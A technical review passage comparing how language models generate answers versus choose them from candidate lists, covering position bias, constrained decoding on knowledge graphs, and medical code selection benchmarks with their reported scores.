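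The judging test also differs from a selection system's task because the test's wrong responses are random. A SNOMED CT concept picked at random would usually have nothing to do with the lungs, so almost any model could reject it as a match for "parenchymal infiltrates". A retriever instead finds the entries most similar to the phrase, such as the procedure "Infiltration". A model can therefore do very well on a broad mix of true and false statements and still choose badly among the five nearest entries.

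### From judging one fact to choosing among several

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested the premise on facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they checked whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was correct. The models consistently learned to judge a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly.

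GPT-5.4 showed the same gap on real basketball results. When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the scores of professional games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If one person has the right score and another has a wrong one, and each asks the model to confirm theirs, it confirms only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2%, both 10%, and neither 18%.

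Alice has only one rival, and each additional rival gives the model another chance to accept a false score. Suppose the model judges each candidate separately and its mistakes are independent, and the system picks at random among the scores it accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. At the same rates of 80% and 88%, the system would be right 84% of the time with two candidates, 65% with five and 49% with ten. With ten candidates, choosing would be no better than asking for the score outright. Accuracy could be higher if the model compared the candidates with one another, or lower if a good retriever supplied the rivals.

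Davidson and colleagues also found that models reject some wrong answers less often than others. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain rank on the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank a few weeks before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the effect was largest for neighboring weeks. In the training experiments, models that had learned a new answer in place of an old one produced only the new one but accepted both as correct. A knowledge base that keeps superseded entries beside current ones includes this kind of wrong answer among the choices.

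### The same tasks, written and chosen

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the same 1,080 tasks both in writing and by choosing. In each task, the model must allocate objects, schedule a meeting, choose an apartment or match two groups, with some doubt about people's preferences, the goal or the constraints. It has to decide whether it can act anyway, needs to ask a question, or must propose loosening a constraint because no solution exists, and then supply the action, question or change. Solver programs determined which answers were correct.

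In the written version, the prompt specified exactly what an answer had to contain. In the multiple-choice version, the model received four complete answers, two that acted and two that intervened with a question or a change. The one fully correct answer appeared in each of the four positions equally often.

| Model | Fully correct, written | Fully correct, chosen | Chosen, corrected for guessing |
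|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The last column estimates the share of questions each model gets right without guessing. If the model picks at random among the four options on all the others, and gets a share s right in total, the estimate is (s − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4). The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two options guesses right half the time, and written answers also include lucky guesses. With the correction, Gemini's gain disappears, Astra's shrinks to about two points, and Claude's loss grows to ten.

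The menu also made some problems easier to solve. Astra's improvement came entirely from the constraint tasks, where its fully correct answers rose from 327 to all 360. On the other 720 tasks, its total fell by one. In a constraint task, a model that writes its own answer has to find out whether any arrangement meets all the requirements. If the menu contains an arrangement that does, the model only has to check it. Davidson and colleagues call this a computational gap and distinguish it from the gap between recalling and recognizing a fact. A list of medical codes helps less in this way, because checking a code against a discharge summary is itself the difficult part.

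Claude gained slightly less on constraints, rising from 329 fully correct answers to 356, and lost far more elsewhere, falling from 324 to 277 on tasks about preferences and from 292 to 265 on tasks about the goal. Much of the loss came from needless interventions. Of the 540 tasks on which it should have just acted, Claude asked a question or proposed a change on 89 when writing and on 174 when choosing. Every menu contained two well-formed interventions, which may have made intervening seem more reasonable than it did when Claude wrote its own answer. Li and colleagues conclude that supplying candidates does not uniformly improve decisions. Their candidates came from a test generator, not a knowledge base, so the experiment is better evidence about choosing in general than about recalling facts.

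A list of options can reveal the correct answer even to a model that hasn't seen the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on legal multiple-choice items with the question removed. Moving the correct option through all four positions changed the average scores by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the models were using the content of the options, and a preference for certain positions explained very little of their success.

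Two earlier studies found little or no advantage in choosing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tests, each in a written and a multiple-choice form. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. This comparison is relative to people, who usually recognize good answers more easily than they produce them. It doesn't show that the models chose worse than they wrote, because human raters judged whether each written answer was acceptable, while a choice counted only if it was the reference answer.

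Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at choosing answers than writing them. They had a model write several answers to a question and scored one picked at random. Then they showed the model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored that one the same way. Choosing had no statistically significant advantage in 54 of 56 combinations of model and test. On a trivia test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.9% for writing and 80.1% for choosing, while the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The strongest models tended to gain from choosing, but only by a point or two.

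In this design, the model writes every candidate itself, so it does not get the help that a list of options normally gives. Choosing makes no difference if the candidates all agree, and it cannot produce a correct answer if they are all wrong. A retriever, by contrast, can supply an answer that the model would never have written. Jiang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the idea that a model can improve by reviewing its own answers, but only indirect evidence against selection from a store.

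Newer results are more favorable to choosing. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on figures from mythology, in a setup closer to selection from a knowledge base. The ten candidates filled the same role in different traditions, so matching the topic did not help. The models averaged 67% accuracy when choosing and 26% when writing in English. Random guessing would score 10%, and correcting for it lowers the accuracy for choosing to about 63%, so guessing explains little of the difference.

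*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models can write as if from the period 1831 to 1930. The researchers showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each beside a genuine one. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. Correcting for guessing between two options lowers this to between 42% and 68%, still a substantial share of the questions that the models had failed in writing. *Chronologic* contrasts this with the 2023 paradox and suggests that reasoning may have changed the balance between writing and choosing, or that historical prose may be easier to criticize than to write. A model might also recognize genuine period prose by its style alone.

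Models can even keep the ability to choose the right answer after losing the ability to write it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined pruned models, meaning models that engineers had made smaller by removing some of their parameters. On one set of questions, three of these models picked the right option but failed to write the right answer in 28% to 50% of cases, a problem that a multiple-choice score alone would not have shown.

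Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how closely the wrong options resemble the right one. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People scored consistently high on both. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues made the alternatives easier to rule out, by replacing a model's wrong trivia answers with the correct answers to other questions, choosing beat writing by a wide margin. In the mythology test, 49% of the wrong picks on questions about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if errors had been spread evenly. Retrievers are designed to supply candidates that resemble each other, so the large gains on easy lists are a poor guide to how well selection will work on medical codes.

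### The order and length of the list

A model's choice can also depend on a candidate's position in the list. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% between different orders of the same options, according to the summary in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026). They attributed the gaps to questions on which a model was uncertain between its top choices.

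The effect is much smaller in stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the answers from leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25% to 30% of the answers from small models. Roughly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed about the same. A small model could therefore code a quarter of the same records differently if the list were reordered, even though its accuracy score barely changed.

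Some position bias remains when no option is clearly correct. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented models with crisis scenarios and shuffled the five possible decisions each time, so a model without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. In 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the other positions between 18.8% and 20.0%.

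The position of the option to abstain also affects a model's answers. In the Korean study, a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it was the first of three options, and about 95% of the time when it was second or third. The average difference is small, but 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and an abstention solely because the options had moved. Where a designer puts "none of these" in a list of candidates will therefore change some of the results.

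Long lists strengthen the preference for early candidates. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates and found that most picks clustered near the front, especially with smaller models. The clustering persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so it came from the order of the candidates, not their numbers. Retrievers normally put their best match first, so a model with this bias will tend to confirm the retriever's ranking and will appear to choose well when the top match is right. Shuffling the candidates before giving them to the model would show how much the model contributes on its own.

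A common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, and average the results. *OSCAR* (2026) shows mathematically that this removes the advantage of either position but leaves the judge less able to tell good candidates from bad ones. Let x be the difference in quality between two candidates, γ the judge's sensitivity to quality and β its preference for the first position. The probability that the judge prefers the better candidate is σ(γx + β) when that candidate comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the candidates are equally good, the two probabilities correctly average 1/2. But if γ = 1, x = 1 and β = 2, they are 95% and 27%, which average 61%, whereas a judge without the bias would prefer the better candidate 73% of the time. *OSCAR* recovers the true sensitivity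 by including position in the statistical model.

Position bias and the growing number of rivals limit how much a designer can gain by lengthening the list to raise candidate recall. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose a longer list raises recall from 84% to 95%. The system gets more answers right only if it picks the correct entry in more than 756 of the 950 questions where that entry is listed, or about 80%. If that share drops from 90% to 75%, the system gets about 713 answers right instead of 756, even though the correct entry is on the list for 110 more questions.

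## Controlled experiments on knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs allow a more direct test of selection because researchers can turn the constraint on or off while keeping the model, prompt and graph the same. They can also look up each fact the model writes, and so count invented facts separately from wrong answers.

### The questions and the scores

The task is to answer a question in ordinary English by naming one or more entities from a graph, usually Freebase. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) takes its questions from Google searches, such as "Who plays Ray Barone?" Each needs at most two triples to answer. Complex WebQuestions builds harder questions from these, and some of the harder ones need four triples. GrailQA and GraphQ test how well a system handles questions unlike those it was trained on.

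Suppose the answer key to "Which countries share a border with Spain?" lists Andorra, France, Morocco and Portugal, and a system answers "France and Italy". The Hit score gives full credit, because at least one correct answer appears. Hits@1, a stricter version, looks only at the system's top answer. F1 also penalizes the wrong and missing countries. Half of the system's answers are right (precision) and it found a quarter of the correct ones (recall), so

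F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.33

About one in eight WebQSP questions has ten or more correct answers, so a system can have a high Hit score and a much lower F1.

"Exact match" has two meanings. Gu and colleagues use it for a database query that matches the reference query. In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) use it for an answer that matches the reference answer character for character, so a correct date in another format counts as wrong. One of their systems scored 17% on WebQSP by exact match and 63.5% when a language model judged the same answers.

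None of these scores measures the reasoning. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore multiplies F1 by a measure of how well the graph supports the reasoning. A product of 0.5 could come from perfect answers with half of the reasoning invented, or from fully supported reasoning with an F1 of 0.5, so the two numbers are more useful when reported separately.

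### Choosing whole queries

When Gu and colleagues introduced Pangu in 2022, its main competitors used a language model to write the database query token by token, in some cases with a mask that blocked invalid tokens. In Pangu, an ordinary program builds candidate queries and the language model only scores them. The table shows F1 scores on GraphQ and on GrailQA, with the GrailQA results split by how familiar the questions were.

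| System | Familiar | New combinations | New subjects | GrailQA overall | GraphQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu with BERT-base | 87.1 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 79.9 | 52.0 |
| ArcaneQA with BERT-base | 88.9 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 73.7 | 34.3 |
| TIARA | 90.6 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 78.5 | not tested |
| DecAF | 89.9 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 78.7 | not tested |

Pangu scored 79.9 overall on GrailQA, slightly ahead of DecAF's 78.7, although DecAF used a much larger model. Pangu trailed all three competitors on familiar questions, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its short training. Judging queries is easier to learn than writing them, so Pangu needed at most two passes through the training data and had less time to memorize the queries in it. Its advantage was largest on subjects absent from the training data.

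The comparison between Pangu and ArcaneQA on GraphQ is the most informative. Both systems used BERT-base and could produce only queries that the database can run, and Pangu took its list of entities from ArcaneQA. The gap of almost 18 points therefore can't be explained by query validity or entity recognition. The main remaining difference is that ArcaneQA chose one token at a time while Pangu compared whole queries, though the two were also trained differently.

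Gu and colleagues also compared the systems with very little training data. When T5-base, a small model, wrote queries freely, most were invalid, even though the researchers always gave it the relations it needed. ArcaneQA did better by using a mask to prevent invalid queries, and Pangu, with the same language model as ArcaneQA, scored higher still by choosing among complete queries.

Most of Pangu's remaining errors happened before the model made any choice. Gu and colleagues examined 200 mistakes by a larger version built on the three-billion-parameter model T5-3B. In 62% of them, the software that recognizes entities in the question had missed one. Pangu builds its queries outward from those entities, so it could not propose the right query, however good the model's scores were. Another 12.5% came from ending the search at the wrong point, 10.5% from ambiguous or faulty reference queries,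 and 6.5% from an irrelevant entity supplied by the recognition software. The other 8.5% included wrong relations and comparisons.

These figures give a rough estimate of the candidate recall r and the picking accuracy p from the previous section. This version of Pangu produced the exact reference query for 75.8% of the questions and failed on 24.2%. Missing entities account for 62% of the failures, or about 15% of all questions. The right query was therefore available for at most 85% of questions (r), and the model picked it for about 89% of those (p). A perfect scorer would have raised the success rate from 76% to 85%, and perfect entity recognition could have raised it to about 89% if the model had picked equally well on the extra questions.

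Codex made different errors when it scored candidates using a few examples in its prompt and no further training. Missing entities caused just 22% of its mistakes, while wrong relations or classes caused 25.5% and missing conditions 16.5%. The candidates were still valid by design, but the model was much worse at telling them apart.

Prompting alone also did poorly on these tests in later work. In *Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents* (2026), a prompt-only baseline reached an F1 of 30.6 on GrailQA and 22.3 on GraphQ, far below Pangu's earlier scores with BERT.

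### Real paths, wrong answers

Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR), which uses a mask to allow only paths that exist in the graph, appears to improve answers substantially. Luo and colleagues report that ChatGPT's Hit score rose from 59.3 to 92.6 on WebQSP and from 34.7 to 72.7 on Complex WebQuestions when its prompt included GCR's paths.

Most of this improvement probably came from access to the graph, not from the mask. A competing system, GNN-RAG+RA, retrieves paths from the graph and then lets a language model write freely. Its Hit scores were 90.7 and 68.7, and its F1 scores of 73.5 and 60.4 were practically the same as the 73.2 and 60.9 of GCR with ChatGPT.

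Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the mask by removing it. On Complex WebQuestions, the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed, but the share of those correct answers whose path existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. The rest came with invented paths, probably because the models produced the answer from memory or by guessing and made up the steps. On WebQSP, both measures fell. In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the two measures assess different properties.

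The mask guaranteed the 100%, so a lower figure could only have come from a software bug. Luo and colleagues also calculated it only for correct answers, which excludes every case where a real path led to a wrong answer. For example, when asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a real path from Bligh to a government position and then to Queensland. It answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

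Such errors were common before the final step, in which ChatGPT reviews the proposed paths and answers. When Luo and colleagues left out this step, precision on Complex WebQuestions was only 32.8%. About two thirds of the proposed answers were wrong, although every path existed in the graph. Adding the review removed many of the wrong answers and raised precision to 61.1%, even though ChatGPT was unmasked and could still invent facts.

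The mask also did not enable a model to choose relevant paths. Luo and colleagues trained their path-writing model, Llama-3.1-8B, on paths that connect questions to answers. When they used the same model without this training, with the same mask and ChatGPT still giving the final answer, the Hit score on WebQSP dropped from 92.7 to 28.3. A model almost nine times as large, also without this training, reached only 38.5, while a trained model with half a billion parameters reached 87.5. ChatGPT scored 59.3 without the graph, so real but irrelevant paths seem to have made its answers considerably worse.

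More candidates did not always help. Paths of up to two triples gave better results on WebQSP than paths of up to three or four, which reach more of the graph but add irrelevant routes. F1 was highest when the model proposed 10 paths. When it proposed 20, it found more of the correct answers, but F1 fell.

Luo and colleagues also tried GCR, without retraining it, on 100 questions from each of three other tests, which covered medical exams, common sense and general trivia. The trivia test used Freebase again, and the other two used different graphs. On the medical questions, ChatGPT's score rose from 64 to 66 and GPT-4o-mini's from 75 to 79, but differences of two and four questions could easily be due to chance. The gains on the trivia and common-sense tests were between three and seven questions.

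### The same prompt with and without a mask

In *Decoding on Graphs*, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the mask more cleanly by running the same prompt with and without it on three open models, which they did not train. The prompt contained the graph, three worked examples and an instruction to write out a chain of triples before answering.

The mask improved Hits@1 for every model on every test, but only by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 72.1% to 75.6% on Complex WebQuestions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions all require several facts, asking the three models to write out the triples raised their scores by 21 to 29 points over answering directly, and the mask then added two to three more.

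The mask had a greater effect on the reasoning. It eliminated triples that were absent from the graph or did not connect to the rest of the chain, which made up 11% to 20% of the triples the models wrote without it. But the masked chains had F1 scores of 69 to 80 against the reference reasoning for 2WikiMultiHopQA, so many of their triples were genuine but still wrong for the question.

These untrained models did far better under a mask than the untrained Llama in GCR. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues put the graph in the prompt, so the models had information about where a path led before they began generating it. In GCR, the model chooses each token without access to the rest of the graph. When Li and colleagues gave the models only the triples they could choose next, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 92.6% to 86.3% on WebQSP and from 73.7% to 68.5% on Complex WebQuestions. The other two models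 lost less.

Improving the candidates helped more than masking did. Li and colleagues replaced the graph in the prompt with a smaller one from a retriever that other researchers had trained on the same kind of questions. Scores on Complex WebQuestions rose by 8 to 11 points, to between 80% and 85%. Scores fell slightly on WebQSP, where the full graph had already worked well.

Masks have a larger effect on accuracy when the model writes a database query. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, tested a system that first writes the outline of a query and then fills in the entities and relations. What it can write is restricted by rules about grammar, the outline and the part of the graph around the question's entities. These rules raised Hits@1 on WebQSP from 65.5% to 73.8%, and F1 on LC-QuAD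 1.0, which uses a graph drawn from Wikipedia, from 70.2 to 79.1. A malformed query returns nothing, so preventing one can turn a certain failure into a correct answer. A model that writes its answer in words can be right even if it invents its path, as GCR was without its mask.

The effect of a mask also depends on whether it applies to the answer or the reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking the final answer generally improves it if the reasoning before it stays the same, because the mask removes invalid answers and shifts their probability to valid ones. Masking the reasoning can also help, but only if the reasoning that the constraint allows meets a further condition. GCR and *Decoding on Graphs* mask the reasoning and leave the answer free, so they do not get the more general benefit of masking the answer.

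### When the model already knows the answer

ReFactX, the system of Pozzi and colleagues, applies a mask to a much larger store of over 800 million facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph maintained by volunteers. The model reasons in ordinary text and writes "Fact:" when it needs information. The mask then forces it to complete a fact that exists in Wikidata, after which it writes freely again. For comparison, the same models received the same prompts without the mask and generated the "facts" from memory.

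Pozzi and colleagues tested models on 200 questions from each of three public collections and 278 questions about an anonymized company graph from a large European central bank. The models are unlikely to have seen the bank's data in training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by a language model. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the accuracy and precision reported in the paper.

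| Test | Mask | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (general knowledge) | off | 82.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| | on | 56.0% | 5.0% | 39.0% |
| WebQSP | off | 80.5% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
| | on | 63.5% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | off | 56.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% |
| | on | 81.0% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Bank | off | 18.3% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| | on | 42.8% | 42.8% | 14.4% |

The mask reduced wrong answers on all four tests, but it increased right answers only where the model's own knowledge was limited. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it raised the larger Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy from 45% to 92.5%. On Mintaka and WebQSP, all four models that Pozzi and colleagues tested gave fewer right answers with the mask.

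When the mask lost a right answer, the model usually gave no answer rather than a wrong one. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they found no supporting fact. Without the mask, a model could always invent one, so it rarely had to decline. With the mask, it sometimes failed to find the fact it needed, or ran out of space while searching, and gave no answer to a question it could have answered from memory. On Mintaka, the mask lost Llama 26 right answers per 100 questions and prevented 11 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

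The bank questions show how a model can reach a false conclusion from true facts. The larger Qwen model answered 79% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but it and Llama each answered fewer than 10% of the counting questions correctly. To count a company's subsidiaries, for example, a model has to write out every relevant fact and recognize when the list is complete. If it stops one fact short, the total is wrong even though every fact it listed is true. Pozzi and colleagues suggest leaving such questions to a database query, which can count reliably.

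The language models in all these comparisons came out in 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models. A stronger model might choose better paths and gain more from the graph. It might also recall more answers without the graph, in which case a mask would block correct answers more often.

### Questions that the graph can answer

The test sets also make the graph look more complete than it is. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) states an assumption common in this research, that the graph contains all the entities in the question and the answers. Li and colleagues enforced this assumption by removing questions whose answer did not appear in their prepared graph. They kept 2,617 of the 3,531 test questions in Complex WebQuestions, so their results leave out about a quarter of the test, all of them questions whose answers a masked path could not have reached.

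Luo and colleagues report that GCR, when asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, answered "Ken Barlow". The actor is William Roache, but the graph did not record who played the character. *TRIAGE* (2026) calls this kind of error a silent failure, because nothing in the output shows whether the graph or the model is at fault.

The scores also don't measure whether an answer is true outside the graph. GrailQA, GraphQ and WebQSP come with a reference query for each question, and whatever that query returns from Freebase counts as correct. The version of GraphQ that Gu and colleagues used relies on a copy of Freebase from August 2015, so a system that gave a more recent answer would be marked wrong.

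## Tests on closed lists of codes and names

Almost every score in the knowledge-graph experiments required a reference answer. With a closed list of codes, researchers can count invented codes just by checking each one against the list, but trained coders often disagree about which code is right.

The lookup is most informative when few of the strings a model could write are real codes. The International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2) uses codes made of a letter and two digits, such as A03 for fever. That format allows 2,600 codes and the classification has about 1,300 categories, so a code made up at random would exist about half the time. SNOMED CT codes are long numbers ending in a check digit, and a made-up one hardly ever exists. A test on SNOMED CT therefore detects nearly all invented codes, while a test on a short, dense list mistakes some of them for real codes chosen wrongly.

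### Codes written from memory

Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68 hospital discharge summaries, whose answer key contains 24,087 coded phrases. They compared three ways of writing codes from memory with one way of choosing them. The table shows the share of all codes that do not exist in the US release of SNOMED CT, with the share of distinct codes in brackets.

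| What the model had to do | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write codes for phrases in the prompt | 14.3% (38.2%) | 13.6% (34.5%) | 19.3% (52.5%) |
| Find the phrases, count characters to locate them, write codes | 12.2% (19.5%) | 13.6% (42.2%) | 18.8% (55.0%) |
| Find the phrases, number their occurrences, write codes | 13.6% (28.3%) | 10.9% (24.9%) | 17.8% (34.5%) |
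| Find the phrases, choose from five candidates | 0% (0%) | 0.003% (0.02%) | 0.003% (0.02%) |

The two shares differ because invented codes repeat less often than real ones. If a model writes one real code 90 times and ten invented codes once each, 10% of all the codes it writes are invented, but so are 91% of its distinct codes. The share of all codes, 11% to 19% in this study, is the better guide to how often a record would receive a code that doesn't exist.

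Depending on the model and the task, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, usually because the final check digit was wrong. A program could catch most of them by recomputing that digit, without a copy of the vocabulary.

Other errors are harder to catch. About 4% to 5% of the distinct codes that the models wrote from memory were real but retired. The models also mixed in codes from national and company extensions of SNOMED CT, and GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to another vocabulary. For "MCV", a measure of the size of red blood cells, it gave 787-2, a code from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. This counts as an invented item because SNOMED CT doesn't contain it, even though it identifies the test correctly.

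The models invented codes even for some phrases that had real ones. Born and colleagues found that at least half of the 100 phrases with the highest rates of invention for each model and task had a real code somewhere in the answer key. Abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCH and RDW, led to the most invented codes. Only the prompt that required character counting let a model writing from memory decline, by returning nine zeros if it was unsure, and the rates of invention under that prompt were much the same as under the others.

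When the prompt supplied the phrases, missing one could not affect the result, so each code falls into exactly one of three groups. The middle column can be derived from the other two.

| Model | Right code | Real code, but wrong | Invented code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

For this list, models writing freely produced two to four times as many real but wrong codes as invented ones. A hospital could use a computer to delete every invented code, but only 35% to 52% of the remaining codes would be right.

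### Choosing from five retrieved candidates

With five candidates for each phrase, GPT-5.2 invented no codes. Opus and Sonnet invented one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop" respectively. The restriction to the list was only an instruction in the prompt, and a software check against the list would have caught both invented codes.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear, because one of the two main scores rose and the other fell. The next table compares choosing from candidates to the most similar writing task, in which the model found the phrases and numbered their occurrences.

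| Model | F1, written | F1, chosen | Overlap, written | Overlap, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 18.7% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

The overlap score compares characters. Let P_c be the characters that the system labels with concept c, and G_c the characters that the answer key labels with it. The score for the concept is

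IoU_c = |P_c ∩ G_c| / |P_c ∪ G_c|

and the final score is the average over concepts. A concept that appears hundreds of times therefore counts no more than one that appears once, whereas a score that counts phrases gives the common concept hundreds of times the weight.

In a set of 100 phrases, one blood test might appear 91 times and nine rare conditions once each. A system that codes only the blood test correctly would get 91% of the phrases right, but its average accuracy across the ten concepts would be 10%. A system that codes only six of the rare conditions correctly would get 6% of the phrases right but average 60% across the concepts.

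Something similar may have happened here. Discharge summaries are full of abbreviated blood tests, and the retriever searched with the phrase alone. Matching "K" to "Serum potassium measurement" is hard without the surrounding text. A rare condition written out in full is easier to match with its official name. Failures on abbreviations would reduce F1 sharply but affect only a few concepts in the overlap score.

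The models also seem to have coded too many phrases. Each Claude model invented one code, a rate of 0.003%, which implies that it returned around 33,000 codes, compared with 24,087 in the answer key. The extra codes lower precision, but they cannot explain why recall also fell, from 55% to 25% for Opus.

The F1 scores may also not be comparable. GPT-5.2 coded only 29.8% of the phrases correctly when the prompt supplied them, yet its recall was 45.0% when it had to find the phrases as well. Opus shows the same pattern, with 45.3% and 55.3%. A model should not do better on the harder task. One possible explanation is that models received some credit in the writing task for finding a phrase even if the code was wrong, in which case the drop in F1 exaggerates how much choosing from candidates lowered performance. On the overlap score, all three models did better when they found the phrases themselves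 and chose from candidates than when they wrote codes for phrases supplied in the prompt.

Born and colleagues also calculated a version of the overlap score that gives partial credit for concepts close in meaning to the right one. Choosing from the retrieved candidates raised this score from 17–27% to 41–45%, so many of the wrong picks were near misses. But the score measures closeness with OpenAI embeddings, as did the retriever that selected the candidates, so it will favor a system whose wrong answers all come from that retriever. A near miss can also matter to a patient, as when a system records "Adverse reaction" instead of "Adverse reaction to drug".

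The retriever was also weak, with no second program to rerank the results before the list was cut to five. Born and colleagues do not report candidate recall, so readers cannot tell how often the right concept was missing from the list and how often the model overlooked it. The low F1 scores apply to this pipeline and are weak evidence of how accurate selection could be with a better one.

The researchers' commercial interest matters for some of these numbers, but not for the count of invented codes, which depends only on the official release. They used their own product to revise the answer key, and they mark its F1 of 89.9% as an unfair comparison. A key that follows how one product divides phrases will penalize systems that divide them differently. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove links from the key that looked wrong. It removed 13%, including some valid ones, such as the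 code for vomiting in "no vomiting".

KIRI, an open-source system based on a dictionary, invented no codes and scored an F1 of 77.6%. This shows that a system can take codes only from the list and still achieve good accuracy on these summaries. However, KIRI had the advantage of learning from 204 other summaries labeled in the same way as the test.

### How much the search engine contributes

Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, separated the retriever's contribution from the model's. They took 437 expressions people had typed into a Brazilian search engine for ICPC-2 codes. The engine compares each expression with 73,563 entries, including colloquial terms and acronyms, each linked to a code. They gave 33 language models each expression with its search results and asked for the best code or an empty answer.

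| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o choosing from search results | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| First search result, no language model | 0.80 |
| Best model (GPT-4.5 preview) choosing from 100 results | 0.87 |

The search engine alone accounts for 0.37 of the 0.44-point difference between the top and bottom rows, and the best model adds the other 0.07. GPT-4o did worse than a program that took the first result, so letting a model choose can even lower the score. The comparison mixes models, and GPT-4.5 might have scored higher than 0.43 from memory, which would make the search engine's share of the gain smaller for that model.

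These F1 scores are higher than the share of right answers. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues use

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right codes, FP the number of wrong codes, and FN the number of times a system declined although the results contained a right code. A system that always takes the first result never declines, so FN is zero. If it is right for a share t of the expressions, its F1 is 2t/(1 + t), and a score of 0.80 means that t is only about 67%. The formula also gives no direct credit for correctly declining, although it does avoid the penalty for a wrong code.

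The test also accepts more answers than would be correct when coding a real record. "Chest pain" can have four different codes, depending on whether the pain comes from the heart, the muscles or the lungs, or has no stated source. The benchmark accepts all four because there is no patient record to decide between them. The typical expression had four acceptable codes among the first ten results.

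Most of the models returned hardly any invalid codes and chose only from the search results. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues suspect that these results kept invalid codes rare, but they did not test this. ICPC-2 also uses so many of its possible codes that some invented codes would have counted as valid.

The researchers divided the wrong codes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model that reasons before it answers, into three groups. In 49% of cases, the right code was in the search results but the model picked another. In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one anyway. In the remaining 16%, the search missed a suitable code. These figures leave out cases where the model declined when it should have answered.

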